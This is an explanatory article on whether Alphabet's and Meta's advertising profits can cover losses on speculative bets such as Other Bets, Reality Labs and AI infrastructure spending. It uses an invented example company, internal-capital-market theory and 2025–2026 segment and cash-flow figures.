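# Can advertising profits absorb failed bets at Alphabet and Meta? The metaverse, AI spending and the risk of an advertising slump

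## How advertising profits pay for speculative projects

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earn most of their money by selling advertising. For years both have spent part of that money on speculative projects, or bets, whose returns are highly uncertain and which the core business could run without. Alphabet has funded self-driving cars and drug discovery, and Meta has funded virtual reality headsets. Both now spend far more on artificial intelligence (AI), and in the third quarter of 2026 each spent more on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets than its day-to-day business produced in cash. Whether advertising could absorb the loss if the AI spending failed depends first on how advertising produces cash and how that cash moves from one business to another.

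In 2025 advertising brought in $294.7 billion of Alphabet's $402.8 billion in revenue, or 73%, according to its annual report on *Form 10-K*. Meta earned almost all of its revenue from ads that year, $196.2 billion of $201.0 billion, according to filing tables reproduced by edgar.tools.

### Selling advertising by auction

Google and Meta set most of their ad prices by auction. Each time someone runs a search or scrolls to an ad slot in a feed, software compares bids from advertisers who want to reach that person and picks a winner in a fraction of a second. Advertisers set these bids in advance, often as a maximum price for a click or a purchase. Both companies weigh each bid by the estimated chance that the person will respond, because an ad that nobody clicks may earn nothing. They also adjust for the quality of the ad, so the highest bid does not always win.

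Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and the software estimates a 5% chance of a click, so showing the ad is worth 10 cents on average. An airline bids $3, but its ad has only a 2% chance of a click and is worth 6 cents, so the shoe shop wins. In Google's search auction, the winner pays roughly the least that would have kept it ahead. Here that is $1.20 a click, since 5% of $1.20 is also 6 cents. A lower bid from one advertiser can therefore reduce what another pays. If the airline later halves its bid to $1.50, the shoe shop's price drops to 60 cents (ignoring any minimum price), although the shop wants the click as much as before.

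Revenue from search ads is the number of clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. Alphabet reported that paid clicks rose 6% in 2025 and the cost per click rose 7%. Together these make about 13%, which matches the growth in its search revenue. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026 more of the growth came from clicks, which rose 8%, than from price, which rose 4%.

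Showing one more ad costs Google or Meta little, because Google has to produce the page of search results and Meta has to load the feed whether or not an ad appears there. The ad requires a little extra computing, and selling the same ad at a higher price requires no more. The companies have already committed to most of their large costs, such as servers and engineers, before the ad auction starts. Alphabet describes the costs of its technical infrastructure, and parts of its operating expenses, as "generally less variable in nature", and warns that they may not move with revenue.

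The main exception is Alphabet's traffic acquisition costs, which shrink when revenue shrinks. Alphabet pays these to the browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers that send searches to Google, and to the outside websites and apps that carry its ads. They came to $59.9 billion in 2025, or 20.3% of advertising revenue. On outside sites, most of the advertiser's money goes to the site. Some of YouTube's payments for video also depend on revenue. Meta shows its ads mainly in its own apps, so it passes on less of its revenue to others.

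Showing an ad costs little, but the page around it is becoming more expensive to produce. Alphabet expects infrastructure costs to rise significantly because its AI products need more computing power than its older ones. An AI-written answer above the search results adds to the cost of a search whether or not anyone clicks on an ad.

### One advertising dollar in the accounts

Harbour, a small invented company, illustrates where the money goes. It sells $100 million of advertising in a normal year. The second column shows a year in which its advertisers pay 10% less and the only expense it has time to cut is what it owes its partners.

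| $ million | Normal year | Advertising down 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Payments to partners (20% of revenue) | −20.0 | −18.0 |
| Staff, energy and other running costs | −32.0 | −32.0 |
| Depreciation | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| **Operating profit** | **40.0** | **32.0** |
| Tax (20%) | −8.0 | −6.4 |
| Depreciation added back | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **40.0** | **33.6** |
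| Capital expenditure | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **15.0** | **8.6** |

Operating cash flow is the cash a company generates from its day-to-day business. Depreciation is a yearly charge that spreads the cost of an asset, such as a server, over its useful life. It reduces profit, but Harbour paid the cash when it bought the server, so the calculation of operating cash flow adds depreciation back. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, or capex, which is the cash Harbour now spends on new long-lived assets. A company can use free cash flow to pay dividends, buy back its own shares, repay debt or build up savings. Meta also subtracts principal repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like loans.

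The advertising surplus is the cash that advertising produces after its own running costs and taxes, before any is spent on speculative projects. For Harbour it is $40 million in the normal year. Not all of it is available for those projects, because some capital spending replaces worn-out servers that the ads need.

Harbour's accounts can record spending on a bet in two ways. If Harbour hires robotics researchers for $10 million, it expenses their pay, which means it deducts the whole sum from profit at once, and operating profit falls from $40 million to $30 million. If it spends the same on a data centre for the robots, it capitalises the cost, which means it records an asset and deducts the cost from profit over later years. Operating profit hardly changes in the first year, though Harbour has spent just as much cash.

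In the second column, Harbour loses $10 million of revenue but saves only $2 million in payments to partners, so operating profit falls by $8 million. Its incremental margin, the share of each gained or lost dollar of revenue that reaches operating profit, is therefore 80%. Revenue falls by a tenth, but operating profit falls by a fifth and free cash flow by more than two fifths.

Google Services, the part of Alphabet that includes its advertising business, took in $32.4 billion more in 2024 than in 2023 and made $25.4 billion more operating profit, an incremental margin of 78%. In 2025 the incremental margin was 48%. Neither figure isolates the effect of advertising, because lower staff costs in the segment raised the first and higher legal expenses lowered the second. Both are still above the segment's average margin in the year before (35% and 40%), as expected of a business with largely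 fixed costs. But both come from years of growth, and a company that adds staff as it grows may find it harder to cut them as it shrinks.

Alphabet as a whole produced $164.7 billion of operating cash flow in 2025 and spent $91.4 billion on capex, which left $73.3 billion. Operating cash flow is counted after income tax payments, which fell from $27.4 billion in 2024 to $21.5 billion in 2025 although profit before tax rose. Part of that profit was paper gains on investments. But a US law of July 2025 also lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and write off eligible equipment faster, so heavy spending on AI reduces the tax due in the same year and makes operating cash flow look stronger.

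### Where AI costs sit

Meta reports its results in two segments. Family of Apps includes its social apps and their advertising, and Reality Labs includes virtual reality, augmented reality and wearable devices. Alphabet reports three segments. Google Services includes Search, YouTube, other advertising, subscriptions and devices. Google Cloud rents out computing and sells business software. Other Bets includes ventures such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Alphabet lists costs that it assigns to no segment under "Alphabet-level activities".

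The table gives 2025 results. Its profit figures for Meta are the revenue in the filing tables minus the segment costs in Medici List's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a third-party summary of Meta's annual report.

| 2025, $ billion | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet: Google Services | 342.7 | 139.4 |
| Alphabet: Google Cloud | 58.7 | 13.9 |
| Alphabet: Other Bets | 1.5 | −7.5 |
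| Alphabet: Alphabet-level activities | −0.1 | −16.8 |
| Meta: Family of Apps | 198.8 | 102.5 |
| Meta: Reality Labs | 2.2 | −19.2 |

The table has no separate line for AI. Alphabet books the development of its general AI models under Alphabet-level activities, including the researchers' pay and the computing they use. The $16.8 billion on that line, up from $10.5 billion in 2024, is the closest published figure to the cost of Alphabet's frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). It is a poor measure because the line also includes philanthropy, finance and legal departments, some fines, severance pay and gains or losses on currency hedging, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, a glossary for investors. Alphabet charges shared costs such as data centres to its segments, generally according to usage, headcount or revenue. The cost of running an AI model for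 Search users should therefore appear under Google Services, and the cost of running one for a cloud customer under Google Cloud.

The evidence for Meta is less direct, but it suggests that AI costs fall mainly in Family of Apps, the segment that includes advertising. When Meta (2022) introduced its two segments, it defined Reality Labs as hardware, software and content for augmented and virtual reality. It left no costs unallocated, so every operating cost has to fall in one segment or the other. The Medici List summary includes Meta AI, the company's assistant, among the products of Family of Apps. In the outlook published with its 2025 results, Meta expected infrastructure and the hiring of technical staff, particularly for AI, to drive the growth of its expenses in 2026. It expected that growth to fall in Family of Apps, with losses at Reality Labs about level. This evidence doesn't show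 that all model development is counted in Family of Apps, and some AI work for smart glasses presumably counts towards Reality Labs. But most AI development is almost certainly charged to the segment that earns the advertising profits.

AI losses are therefore harder to see than Reality Labs losses, which Meta reported on a single line each quarter. A failed AI project would reduce the margin of Family of Apps, but that segment still made a large profit, and changes in advertising also affected its margin. Meta (2026) reported that operating profit fell 37% in the third quarter while revenue rose 26%, but the split into two segments did not separate AI costs from the other costs of running the apps. The published profit of Family of Apps also understates what the apps alone would have earned, because AI costs have already been deducted.

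Segment profit also leaves out most of the cash spent on capex. Alphabet does not use asset information to evaluate its segments, and its segment tables cover revenue, expenses and profit but not capex. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $91.4 billion went on servers for search ads and how much on training models or serving cloud customers. Any figure for the advertising surplus is therefore an estimate.

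With better disclosure, speculative AI spending would still be hard to separate from the running costs of the ad business, because the same researchers and chips may serve both. A model that chooses which ad to show is a running cost, while a model intended to become a new product is closer to a bet. Alphabet says its early AI investments began as "moonshots" and are now part of its core products, and that AI has been foundational to its advertising for more than a decade.

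### Moving cash inside the company

A division of Alphabet or Meta that wants another billion dollars has to persuade headquarters, rather than the investors or bank that an independent start-up would need. Economists call this an internal capital market, in which headquarters collects the cash that its businesses produce and moves it between them without asking outsiders to approve each transfer. Studies from the 1990s cited by Gautier and Heider found that conglomerates generally do shift money in this way. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, uses segment operating profit to allocate resources in an annual planning process. In February 2026 Waymo announced a $16 billion investment round, and Alphabet supplied a large majority of it.

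The best-known argument for moving money between a company's businesses is economist Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997). Headquarters can take money from one division's project and put it into another's, which Stein calls "winner-picking". A bank can refuse a loan, but it has no right to move money between its borrowers' projects. Suppose two divisions each bring in $10 million. Division A could turn its first $10 million into $15 million and a second $10 million into $13 million, while B could turn $10 million into only $10.5 million. As separate companies that cannot raise outside money, they would end up with a total of $25.5 million. If headquarters gives the whole $20 million to A, the total is $28 million, without any new money from investors.

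The argument holds even if managers are self-interested. Stein allows that chief executives may like running large companies for its own sake. But with a given amount of money, they should still prefer a valuable large company to a worthless one, so they should put the money where it earns most.

The standard objection is that headquarters often does the reverse and props up weak businesses with the profits of strong ones. Stein himself helped to explain how. Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, published in 2000, start from division managers who can spend their time either on productive work or on making themselves more attractive to other employers. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting the work, and so does more of the second. To keep that manager, the chief executive has to satisfy a condition:

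*w* + *γθk*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*)

Here *w* is the manager's cash pay and *θk*(*I*) is the division's output, which grows with its productivity *θ* and the investment *I* it receives. The manager gets a fraction *γ* of that output as private benefit, such as the satisfaction of running something large. On the right, *g*(*r*) is what the manager could get elsewhere after spending effort *r* looking. In a weak division *θ* is low, so the left side may be smaller than the right. The chief executive can close the gap with more pay or a bigger investment budget, and in the model the chief executive gives up less personally by offering the budget. Shareholders would prefer to pay the cash, but they cannot enforce this. Scharfstein and Stein call the result "socialism" inside the company. They expect it to be worst where divisions differ most in strength and where the chief executive has weak financial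 incentives.

The first of those conditions describes Meta well, with one segment earning $102.5 billion and the other losing $19.2 billion. The mechanism fits less well because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, championed the metaverse personally, so there is little need to explain the spending by division managers bargaining for budget. A closer match is the "pet" project, which gives a chief executive unusually large private benefits. Scharfstein and Stein mention this exception but set it aside.

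Evidence from other companies does not settle which account is right. Diversified companies have tended to trade at lower values than comparable sets of specialised ones, which seems to be evidence against winner-picking. But some researchers dispute the finding, and Brusco and Panunzi (2005) note that those who accept it disagree about the cause. It is also hard to tell a weak business from a young one. Google Cloud made about 5 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in 2023 and 24 cents in 2025. Anyone judging it on the 2023 figure alone might have cut its funding.

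Stein's argument depends on conditions that Alphabet may not meet. The model suggests that headquarters may do better with a small and focused set of projects, and Alphabet, which owns a search engine, a taxi service and a drug developer, does not obviously fit that description. The model also assumes that money is short. Brusco and Panunzi quote Stein as writing that "individual projects must compete for scarce funds". In 2025 Alphabet paid for its AI research, its Other Bets and $91.4 billion of capital expenditure, and still spent $45.4 billion buying back its own shares, although it also borrowed that year. With that much cash, headquarters can keep a doubtful project going without taking money from a better one.

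## What it means to absorb a failed bet

Saying that Alphabet or Meta could absorb a failed bet may mean one of four things: the company would still report a profit, it could cover the loss from its own cash, it could still pay its debts, or its shareholders would tolerate the loss without forcing a change. These four tests usually give the same result for a small bet, but a company can pass one and fail another.

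### Profit, cash, debts and shareholders

Harbour, the invented company from the previous section, makes an operating profit of $40 million a year and has $15 million left after tax and capital expenditure. Suppose it also spends $60 million on a data centre for its robots and expects the building to last six years. Depreciation reduces profit by $10 million a year, so Harbour reports an operating profit of $30 million. But it pays the whole $60 million in the first year. Even after a tax saving of $2 million, it has spent $43 million more that year than it took in. Harbour easily passes the profit test but passes the cash test only if it saved enough in earlier years.

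At the start of the second year the robots fail, and nobody else wants the data centre. Harbour writes off the remaining $50 million, a charge accountants call an impairment. This turns its operating profit of $40 million into a loss of $10 million, so this time it fails the profit test. The write-off takes no cash, because Harbour paid the builders the year before. The company ends the year with at least its usual $15 million of free cash flow, so it passes the cash test.

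Existing debts can make a bet harder to absorb. Suppose Harbour had $80 million in the bank before it built the data centre, and had to repay bondholders $80 million at the end of that year. It pays for the building from its savings and reports a profit, but has only $37 million left when the bonds fall due. If lenders have lost confidence in it, Harbour may be unable to repay. It would be safer with no savings and no old debts. It could then borrow the missing $43 million for ten years at 5% and pay about $2 million a year in interest, which is easy for a business that produces $40 million of cash.

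Harbour could pass all three tests and still have to stop because its shareholders object. If it has no debt and spends $10 million a year on robotics researchers, it stays profitable and keeps about $7 million of free cash flow. Shareholders who would rather receive the money as dividends can sell their shares, which pushes down the price, or elect directors who will close the laboratory. Shareholders can also tolerate more losses than the accounts seem to justify. Investors in young drug companies, for example, often accept years of losses in the hope of one success.

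Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 were mixed. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, while capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, more than the cash the company's operations produced. Net profit fell 24%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to a loss of $8.7 billion on Alphabet's stakes in other companies, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reported that such stakes, which include the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic, had brought a gain of $99.0 billion in the second quarter. A rise in the value of a stake brings in no cash until Alphabet sells it, but a gain of that size could hide the failure of a very large project. Operating profit excludes these gains and losses,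 so it is the better figure for the profit test.

### Other kinds of protection

The advertising surplus cushions a company against losses on speculative projects by being large, whereas diversification protects it by providing several sources of income that are unlikely to fail together.

Suppose one company has a single business that brings in $40 million a year, with a 10% chance in any year of bringing in nothing. Another has four independent businesses that bring in $10 million each, with the same 10% risk. Both average $36 million a year. But the company with one business has no income in one year out of ten, while the company with four has none in one year out of ten thousand. The company with four has small setbacks more often, since at least one of its businesses brings in nothing in about 34% of years.

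Alphabet is more diversified than Meta, which gets nearly all its revenue from ads. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over a quarter of Alphabet's total and about three times as much as a year earlier. Xinhua attributed the growth in Cloud's revenue to strong demand for AI from businesses, so this income protects Alphabet better against an advertising slump than against a failure of AI.

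A hedge brings in more money when a bet fails. An airline, for example, can hedge its fuel bill by buying a contract that pays out when oil prices rise. Advertising does not hedge Alphabet's or Meta's bets, since a shoe shop has no reason to bid more for a click when a robotaxi company closes. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic may be a partial hedge. If customers prefer Anthropic's models to Google's, the stake should gain value, but if customers stopped paying for AI altogether, it would lose value too.

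Credit differs from all of these because the company must repay it. At the end of 2025 Alphabet had $10 billion of unused credit lines and a programme for issuing up to $25 billion of short-term debt. Borrowing spreads a loss over more years without making it smaller, and lenders may ask for more interest, or refuse to lend, once a bet has failed. Alphabet gets good terms partly because of its advertising profits, so a fall in those profits could weaken the cushion and the company's credit at the same time.

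### The cushion argument

The argument that advertising could absorb a failed bet has four premises:

1. Size: the advertising surplus exceeds what the bet can lose in a year.
2. Stability: the surplus survives a downturn.
3. Independence: the bet's failure does not shrink the surplus.
4. Stopping: the company can end the spending in time.

The first three fit into one line. Let *S* be the surplus in a normal year, *d* the share of it that a downturn takes away, *f* the share that disappears because the bet has failed, and *L* the most that the bet can lose in a year. Advertising covers the loss in a bad year if

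*S*(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) ≥ *L*

Harbour's surplus is $40 million, twice the $20 million a year that its robots can lose. If a downturn takes 30% of the surplus, the remaining $28 million still covers the loss. If the robots' failure then drives away customers and takes 30% of what remains, Harbour has $19.6 million and can no longer cover the loss, although it could have survived either shock alone. The stopping premise limits the number of years in which Harbour has to be able to cover the loss.

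If the size premise fails, the company needs savings, loans or money from new shareholders even in a good year. It may keep reporting healthy profits for some time, as Harbour did in the year it built its data centre, so an investor who watches only profit will notice the problem late.

If advertising profits are unstable, they can cover losses from a failed bet in ordinary years but not in a recession. The company then has to cut the project for reasons unrelated to its merits, or borrow when lenders are most cautious. Alphabet warns investors that advertisers' spending tends to rise and fall with the economy.

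The advertising surplus can depend on the bet's outcome in two ways. A rival may build a better product that defeats the bet and also draws people away from the pages where the ads appear. Or the company may have built the project so deeply into its ad business that abandoning it would damage that business. In both cases, the company has less surplus after the failure than an analyst would have measured before it.

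If a company can't stop spending, a loss that it could bear for one year may continue for ten. Harbour can close a robotics laboratory by dismissing the researchers, but if it has signed a ten-year lease on a data centre, it still owes the rent. Rijo found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026, some of them stretching past 2031. That is more than six times Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2025. Some of this money will pay for things that profitable businesses need, so the total overstates what Alphabet could lose on AI, but it suggests that Alphabet could not end its spending quickly.

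The four premises concern what a company can afford. Even if all of them hold, shareholders may not tolerate an easily affordable loss if they think the money is wasted.

Analysts at Deutsche Bank made a version of the argument in April 2024, after Meta raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to between $35 billion and $40 billion and its shares fell by as much as 16%. *Meta's investors are worried about the billions it's spending on AI* (Sloan, 2024) quotes the bank as saying that Meta was "leaning into gen AI from a position of strength", as the fastest-growing of the large advertising platforms. The bank added that Meta had gone through a couple of such investment cycles before, and that each had ended well for its shares.

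Deutsche Bank's case was more optimistic than the cushion argument, because the bank expected the spending to succeed and much of the benefit to come through advertising. AI recommendations already accounted for 30% of the posts viewed on Facebook and 50% on Instagram, and their use in Reels, Meta's short-video feed, had increased the time people spent in the app by 8% to 10%. These are good reasons to invest in AI, but they count against the independence premise, because if AI helps to produce the advertising surplus, a failure of AI could reduce it.

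A couple of earlier cycles is also weak evidence, and the sums are now larger. Alphabet's capital expenditure in one quarter of 2026 was more than Meta had planned for all of 2024.

### Alphabet's Other Bets

The premises hold most clearly for Other Bets. Alphabet initially reported that Other Bets had an operating loss of $3.6 billion in 2015, while Google had an operating profit of $23.4 billion. It later revised both figures slightly. Alphabet's *Annual Report* for 2016 listed Waymo, the health company Verily, the home-device maker Nest, an internet provider, two investment funds and the research laboratory X among the businesses in Other Bets.

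The table covers nine of the twelve years from 2014 to 2025. The figures up to 2016 come from that annual report, and those for 2019 to 2021 come from Alphabet's (2022) annual report for 2021. The rest come from *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, a note to Alphabet's 2025 accounts. From 2019 on, Google's profit is the sum of Google Services and Google Cloud.

| Year | Google's operating profit, $ billion | Other Bets operating loss, $ billion | Loss as a share of Google's profit |
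|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2014 | 19.0 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 2015 | 23.3 | 3.5 | 15% |
| 2016 | 27.9 | 3.6 | 13% |
| 2019 | 44.4 | 4.8 | 11% |
| 2020 | 49.0 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 2021 | 88.8 | 5.3 | 6% |
| 2023 | 97.6 | 4.1 | 4% |
| 2024 | 127.4 | 4.4 | 3% |
| 2025 | 153.3 | 7.5 | 5% |

The losses in these nine years add up to $39.6 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow in 2025 alone was nearly twice that. The years are not fully comparable because Alphabet has moved businesses in and out of Other Bets. Nest later became part of Google. In 2023 Alphabet moved DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its central costs, so the low percentages since then leave out Alphabet's frontier AI research.

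An operating loss is also only a rough guide to the cash that a bet uses. Other Bets' loss of $3.6 billion in 2016 included about $1.0 billion of depreciation, similar charges and pay in shares, which used no cash that year. But it left out most of the $1.4 billion that Other Bets spent on buildings and equipment. On these figures, the bets used about $4.0 billion of cash before tax. Tax relief may have covered less of this than expected. In its 2021 report, Alphabet judged that it would probably never use some of the tax benefits that certain Other Bets had built up.

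The jump in 2025 came largely from an unusual $2.1 billion charge for employee pay at Waymo, which Alphabet based on an estimate of the value of Waymo's stock. Such a charge normally grows when the company becomes more valuable, so the reported loss probably widened partly because the bet was going well. Without the charge, the loss would have been $5.4 billion.

The size and stability premises therefore hold by a wide margin. If Google's profit had halved in 2025, it would still have been ten times the loss. The independence premise is also easy to defend, because a failed drug project does not make people search less or advertisers bid less.

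Alphabet has also shown that it can end a bet. In 2020 it stopped supporting Makani, which developed kites that generate electricity, and in January 2021 it announced the closure of Loon, which had used high-altitude balloons to bring internet access to remote areas. Alphabet does not report losses for individual projects, and the effect of these two closures is not visible in its totals. Other Bets lost $0.8 billion more in 2021 than in 2020, while Google's profit rose by almost $40 billion.

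### Waymo's outside money

Alphabet has also brought in other investors to help fund some bets. In January 2017 Temasek, an investment company in Singapore, agreed to pay $800 million for a minority stake in Verily. Waymo first took outside money in 2020. It raised $2.5 billion more in June 2021, most of it from Alphabet, and held another funding round in October 2024, according to Fortune (2026).

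The $16 billion round of February 2026 was much larger. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) gave a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money, and named Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia as leaders of the round. But Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's share at $13 billion, which would leave about $3 billion for everyone else, enough to buy about 2.4% of Waymo at the announced valuation. Outside investors supplied less than a fifth of the money, but their investment also helped set a price for the other shares, most of which Alphabet owned.

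In October 2026 Waymo borrowed for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan from lenders led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Waymo would pay 5.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year. It is also higher than the entire average rate on Alphabet's fixed-rate dollar bonds of November 2025, which was about 4.9%, so lenders evidently saw Waymo as a much riskier borrower than its parent.

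The difference suggests that the lenders expected repayment from Waymo alone. At the end of 2025, certain Alphabet subsidiaries already had $2.0 billion of liabilities for which creditors had no claim on the parent company. If the new loan works the same way and Waymo collapses, Alphabet would lose its investment, and the lenders would lose whatever part of the $5 billion Waymo could not repay. Alphabet might still choose to repay them to protect its own reputation as a borrower.

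So far, outside investors have borne little of the loss in the accounts. Alphabet reports that their share of its subsidiaries' losses was not material in any year from 2023 to 2025. Waymo is also becoming harder to stop. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to use some of the loan to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Closing Waymo after that expansion would mean selling thousands of specialised vehicles and settling with lenders, a bigger task than shutting down Loon and its balloons.

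Alphabet has easily passed the profit test with Other Bets. Even after the losses, it made an operating profit of about $16.5 billion or more in every year of the table. The losses have not threatened its ability to pay its debts either. At the end of 2025 it held $126.8 billion in cash and short-term investments against $48.5 billion of bonds, and it earned about six times as much interest as it paid.

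Alphabet passed the cash test just as easily until 2025, but the third quarter of 2026 is less clear. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, which is small beside Alphabet's operating profit. But capital expenditure, most of it for AI infrastructure, used up all the cash from operations. Alphabet therefore had to draw on savings or outside money for some of its spending, and there is no way to tell which project that money paid for. The company could easily have afforded Other Bets alone, but the much larger bet on AI drew on the same funds. Hong observed that Waymo was relying more on outside investors and lenders while Alphabet's shareholders were punishing it for its spending. Waymo's loan may be a sign of that pressure, although companies with large fleets often borrow to pay for them.

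Shareholders have mostly tolerated Other Bets. In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI, an Alphabet shareholder, publicly called for large cuts in Other Bets' losses, especially at Waymo, but Alphabet kept funding Waymo. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had valued Waymo at about $30 billion five years before its 2026 funding round, and put Alphabet's market value at nearly $4.2 trillion. Losing all of Waymo would have cost shareholders about 3% of that. On 29 October 2026, the day after Alphabet published its third-quarter results, its market value fell by $482 billion, almost four times Waymo's valuation. Analysts attributed the fall to the search business.

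## How much cash advertising leaves after AI spending in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, neither Alphabet's nor Meta's advertising surplus covered all the money the company put into its bets. This is the strictest test of whether advertising profits are large enough to absorb failed bets, because a bet can lose at most the money put into it.

Most of the Alphabet figures in the table come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), which is based on the company's results. *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) covers Meta's revenue, capital expenditure and free cash flow, and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) adds segment profit and operating cash flow. Meta (2026) reported its cash balance in July.

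| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 127.6 | 64.6 |
| Operating profit of the core segment | 39.2 | 17.1 |
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** | **−2.1** |
| Cash and short-term investments | 126.8 (end of 2025) | 90.3 (end of June 2026) |

The core segments are Google Services and Family of Apps. Meta's capital expenditure includes principal payments on finance leases. Family of Apps would have made about $27.0 billion without a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement. The cash balances are from different dates. Alphabet's balance is from before it sold new shares and borrowed heavily in 2026, so it probably held more by September. Meta's balance excludes $13.8 billion of restricted cash, which it could not spend freely.

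Capital expenditure took 40% of Alphabet's revenue, up from 23% a year earlier, and 54% of Meta's.

### The surplus from advertising alone

Alphabet's operating cash flow includes money from Google Cloud, so the advertising surplus is smaller than the table suggests. Google Services made $39.2 billion before tax, which leaves $31.3 billion after taking off 20% for tax, as in Harbour's accounts. Adding back all $17.0 billion of Alphabet's depreciation and pay in shares gives a generous estimate of $48.3 billion for the Google Services surplus, about $3 billion less than Alphabet's capital expenditure. The true surplus is almost certainly lower, because Cloud uses many of the servers and employs many of the staff.

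The same method gives about $35.6 billion for Family of Apps, excluding the settlement charge and assuming depreciation and share pay were the same as in the second quarter. That would have covered Meta's capital expenditure and left $0.7 billion towards Reality Labs' $4.1 billion loss.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the capital expenditure was speculative, but the split doesn't change Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall. If an analyst counts $5 billion of Alphabet's new servers as spending on Search instead of on the AI bet, the bet costs $5 billion less, but Search also has $5 billion less left to fund it.

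How the servers are used affects what a failure would cost, because those that Search needs or cloud customers rent would keep earning money after an AI project closed. Failing the strict test therefore means that the two companies spent more than their income, but not necessarily that a failure of AI would cost more than advertising brings in.

### Spending plans for 2026 and 2027

Alphabet's capital expenditure has risen every quarter since the third quarter of 2025, when it was $24.0 billion. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $132.0 billion, about twice the amount in the same months of 2025. Rijo calculated that Alphabet would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year, which puts the plan at about $195 billion to $205 billion.

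Alphabet has not said how much it will spend in 2027, but its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that capital expenditure would "increase significantly" and promised details with the next results, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a figure of $300 billion without a source, so it is safer to treat it as a forecast than as the company's plan. That would be about two thirds more than the roughly $180 billion in cash that Alphabet's operations produced in the twelve months to September 2026.

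Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Its range at the start of the summer was $125 billion to $145 billion, and it has since raised the lower end twice. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves at least $49 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with $34.9 billion in the third. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reported that Meta was still working on its 2027 budget and had given no range for that year's capital expenditure, but planned to keep investing substantially in AI.

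### Whether one quarter misleads

Operating cash flow can fall while a business does well. If Harbour sells $5 million of advertising in September and its customers pay in October, the sale adds to profit in the third quarter but to cash only in the fourth. Working capital is the money a company has tied up in unpaid sales and unsold goods, minus the bills it has yet to pay.

Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow probably understates how much cash its business generates, because changes in working capital were unusual. They used $17.4 billion of cash, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. That $21.2 billion swing explains why operating cash flow fell 13% while operating profit rose 30%. If working capital had not changed during the quarter, operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion and free cash flow would have been a positive $8.4 billion.

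But some of the cash that went into working capital was itself spending on AI. Alphabet put $3.2 billion into inventory in the quarter and $11.0 billion in the first nine months of the year. It did not explain the increase, but it has begun selling its own AI chips, known as TPUs, as complete systems, and was most likely building up stock to sell. The cost of a TPU that Google installs in its own data centre counts as capital expenditure, while the cost of one it makes for a customer goes into inventory and reduces operating cash flow. Alphabet gets that cash back if the systems sell. If demand for AI fell away, it could be left with chips that few people wanted, and it still had $13.3 billion of inventory at the end of September.

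Other large items have less to do with AI, or no clear connection to it. Customers owed Alphabet $3.9 billion more than at the start of the quarter, tax payments took $3.7 billion, and a category called "other assets" took $7.8 billion. Some of this should reverse. But even without any of these outflows, Alphabet would have produced $59.7 billion, less than the $63 billion it would need for capital expenditure in the fourth quarter at the low end of its plan.

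Longer periods give a milder picture, though the direction is the same:

| Free cash flow, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---:|---:|
| First quarter of 2026 | about 10 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −5.9 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −9.1 | −2.1 |
| First nine months of 2026 | −4.8 | 11.0 |

Operating cash flow rose at both companies over the nine months, by 13% to $127.1 billion at Alphabet and by about 22% to $96.9 billion at Meta. Capital expenditure grew much faster, by about 108% at Alphabet and 71% at Meta.

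Alphabet had $19.7 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, 73% less than in the previous twelve months. The last quarter of 2025 produced about $24.5 billion, more than the whole total, and will drop out of the twelve-month figure when Alphabet next reports results. If operating cash flow in the fourth quarter of 2026 is 13% higher than a year earlier, matching its growth over the first nine months, Alphabet will have negative free cash flow of roughly $9 billion to $19 billion for the calendar year, depending on where capital expenditure falls in its planned range.

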